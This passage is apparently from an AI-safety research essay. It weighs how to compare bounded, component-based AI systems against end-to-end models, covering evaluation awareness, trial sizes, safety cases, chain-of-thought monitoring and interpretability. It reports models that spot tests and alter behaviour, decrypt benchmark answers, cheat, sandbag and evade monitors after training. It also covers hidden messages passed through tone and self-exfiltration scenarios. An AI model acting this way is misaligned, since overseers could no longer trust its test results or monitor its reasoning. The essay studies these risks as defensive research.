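The planters should put the same flaw in both systems, such as favouring one supplier at the end of each quarter. They would train it into the end-to-end model's weights. In the bounded design, they could write it into the code, train it into one component, or split it between two components that each look normal, and they should choose whichever they think is hardest to find. If they always put the flaw in readable code, the bounded design would win easily and the result would mean little. Some copies of each system should have no flaw, so that investigators who suspect everything don't score well.

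### Systems that recognise the test

A trial is informative only if the systems behave as they would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. The study shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on their conclusion.

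Some models do act on the recognition that they are being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reported cases in which a model recognised which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In November, peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it shows that the result of a comparison could depend on how well the test is disguised. A bounded system that cheated 20% of the time in both an obvious test and a disguised one would look far worse than Fable 5.2 in the first and clearly better in the second.

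Developers' reports don't yet give enough information to correct for this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema notes that Anthropic's audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Either is possible because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may also behave badly if it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

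A component that receives a single invoice has little information that could reveal a test, but one that plans the whole job has about as much as an ordinary agent. The testers should therefore measure how well both systems recognise tests. They could run each job with and without a statement that it is a test, and report the difference. They could also ask each system to tell the trial's jobs apart from its own past work. The past work must be the system's own because Li and colleagues found that every judging model rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than other models' transcripts. If the end-to-end system could sort the jobs correctly and the bounded one could not, the trial would be better evidence about the bounded system than about the end-to-end one.

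### How many trials it would take

Suppose the bounded system gets through 3,000 independent jobs without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰,

which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The result therefore rules out failure rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At that rate, a service handling a million jobs a day would have about 1,000 serious failures daily.

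Comparing two systems takes more trials than this. If their failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials that each system needs is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. When one system is twice as safe as the other, the formula gives:

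| Failure rates | Trials needed for each system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million | 47 million |

These figures assume independent trials, but repeated runs of the same job are not independent. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 jobs run 30 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same job is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 440 independent trials. Zero failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 0.7%, so testers should add new jobs before repeating old ones.

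Some of the other outcomes need even more data. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 4,670 trials of each system would produce about 47 failures in one and 23 in the other. If the operators noticed 18 of the 23 in time, the true share could be from about 58% to 90%. Studying planted flaws needs much less data because every flawed system provides a case. If investigators could find the flaw in 70% of bounded systems and 45% of end-to-end ones, about 58 flawed systems of each design would be enough to show the difference. Searching them would take roughly one person-year per design at 32 hours per system, the average in the first round of the sandbagging game.

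The testers must also decide which jobs count before they see the results. Guan and colleagues explain that if researchers keep only the cases with a large apparent effect and then estimate the effect from the same data, the estimate will be too high, because cases where chance inflated the effect are more likely to be kept. A team would make the same mistake if it picked out the types of job on which its design did best after seeing the results.

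Even a very large trial of one CoEm against one rival couldn't show which design is safer, because one system might do better only because its engineers were better. Comparing the designs would require several independent teams to build systems of each kind. This is probably the biggest practical obstacle, since nobody has yet finished even one CoEm.

### Rare disasters and the safety case

No one can run 47 million realistic trials of a system that might cause a disaster. But if builders understand how a disaster would have to happen, they can test the stages separately. Suppose a component can do serious harm only if its sandbox has a leak and the component uses it. Testers attack the sandbox 3,000 times and find no leak. They then open a leak on purpose in 3,000 runs, and the component never uses it. Each result rules out rates above about 0.1%, so together they put the risk below about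 one in a million. Showing that directly would take around 3 million trials.

This calculation depends on the staged leaks resembling real ones and on the component not recognising them as staged. It also covers only the route to disaster that someone anticipated, and a setup mistake like the one behind Anthropic's incidents could open another.

Engineers in other dangerous industries organise such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI researchers have since borrowed the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case based on an inability argument, the claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. To support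 this claim, the sketch identifies specific dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the system lacks each one.

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, designed a safety case for models that have become too capable for that argument alone. It rests on two claims, that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning and that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that could lead to one. For a model that might copy itself out of its developer's servers, testers would check that it can't do this without written reasoning and that the monitor catches it when it plans the escape in writing.

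Each part needs demanding tests. When testers forbid a chain of thought, the model may reason in its answer instead, which leads them to overestimate what it can do without written reasoning. It may also deliberately underperform, which leads them to underestimate it. For the second part, Schulz recommends a method from Emmons and colleagues, in which testers give a model increasing help in evading the monitor. They explain how the monitor works, suggest ways to hide reasoning, provide a private space for planning, and finally train the model to evade it. With enough training, models evaded the monitor completely. Schulz argues that a safety case for a widely used system should assume the model has all the help a prompt can give, because it will eventually read such advice in ordinary text, including research papers.

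A bounded design could use the same two parts, but would need further claims about how the components work together. Each claim has a weak point:

| Claim | How it could break |
|---|---|
| No component can work out a dangerous plan unseen. | The component sandbagged in the test, or its measured limit was an average that hid its best performances. |
| Messages between components would reveal such a plan. | The components pass information in a form that readers miss, such as tone. |
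| The whole system can do nothing dangerous that its builders did not forecast. | Harmless abilities combine, or copies share information through a channel that nobody listed. |
| The system in use is the one the builders described. | Someone gives it a new tool, replaces a component with a newer model, or trains the whole system on its final results. |

Schulz gives a reason to expect the second claim to hold better in a system with separate components. To send a hidden message, a component has to put it in the part of its output that the intended later component will receive. In DeepMind's loan experiment, however, the whole rewritten application went to the next step, and the model learned to use the application's tone. This advantage probably exists only where builders pass on small, fixed pieces of information, such as a number or a date.

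The third claim is the weakest at present, because nobody has published a successful forecast for a complete system. A safety case for a bounded design would therefore have to rely on arguments about its parts, but Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case into separate pieces in a way that obscures how decisions affect one another.

Their main criticism of existing AI safety cases is more favourable to Conjecture's approach: these cases rest on the developer having tested the system before release and found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also run tests, but they point to the design decisions that made a crash unlikely as well, and they keep the safety argument up to date until the aircraft is retired. The builders of a CoEm would have more such decisions to point to, since they would have chosen every step and recorded every part that nobody understands. A developer who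 trains one large network has fewer, but can still restrict what the network can reach.

Developers also have to revise a safety case when the evidence changes. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the security incidents. Builders of a bounded system should say in advance which results would make them raise their own risk rating.

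### Reading the network from inside

So far, the comparison has treated the end-to-end system as opaque, which may be unfair. If people could interpret the network's internal computation directly, they would not need the text it produces to be complete, and the main reason to choose a bounded design would be weaker.

A neuron in a network is a unit that produces a single number, and researchers say it fires when that number is far from zero. For years, most researchers believed that neurons mixed unrelated concepts. In a famous example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts mixed together in the first, and studied the second network instead.

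In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s report. Other neurons seem to start with one idea and extend to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Counting each neuron's positive and negative firing separately, Cammarata estimates that in one open language model about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

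In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by Goodfire in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92% of neuron activity in part of a model each time it ran, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model could use the description to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that made the neuron fire from random text.

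Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what each neuron adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Gospel writer. Its role makes sense once a reader looks at its effect as well as what activates it.

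Understanding individual neurons is still far from understanding what a network is doing, because neurons can have effects together that none has alone. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, though these generally have related meanings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the LessWrong user inneratom-ai, repeated Goodfire's silencing test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but many more in total, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%.

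The results on safety tasks are mixed. Neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviours in Shone and Dunlap's second study, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained to detect it. In AuditBench, tools that looked inside the model did worse than the best tools that only questioned it. One of the tools that looked inside, meant to make the model more honest, cut the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Those tools were not built on the new work on neurons, so their results may understate what is now possible.

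Anthropic's interpretability team has become less ambitious about fully understanding models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on uses that could help safety work now or within 18 months, such as catching misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Such monitoring could make end-to-end systems safer even if nobody understands most of the network.

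A fair trial should let the operators of the end-to-end system use the best internal monitoring available when the trial starts. The bounded system's operators should have it too, because most of their components would also be neural networks. They may benefit more, since inneratom-ai's results suggest that a small network has far fewer active neurons to check at each step. To separate the effect of the bounded design from the effect of monitoring, the testers could run both systems with and without internal monitoring. If the bounded design had fewer undetected failures only when monitoring was off, its advantage would last only until other developers adopted the same monitoring tools.
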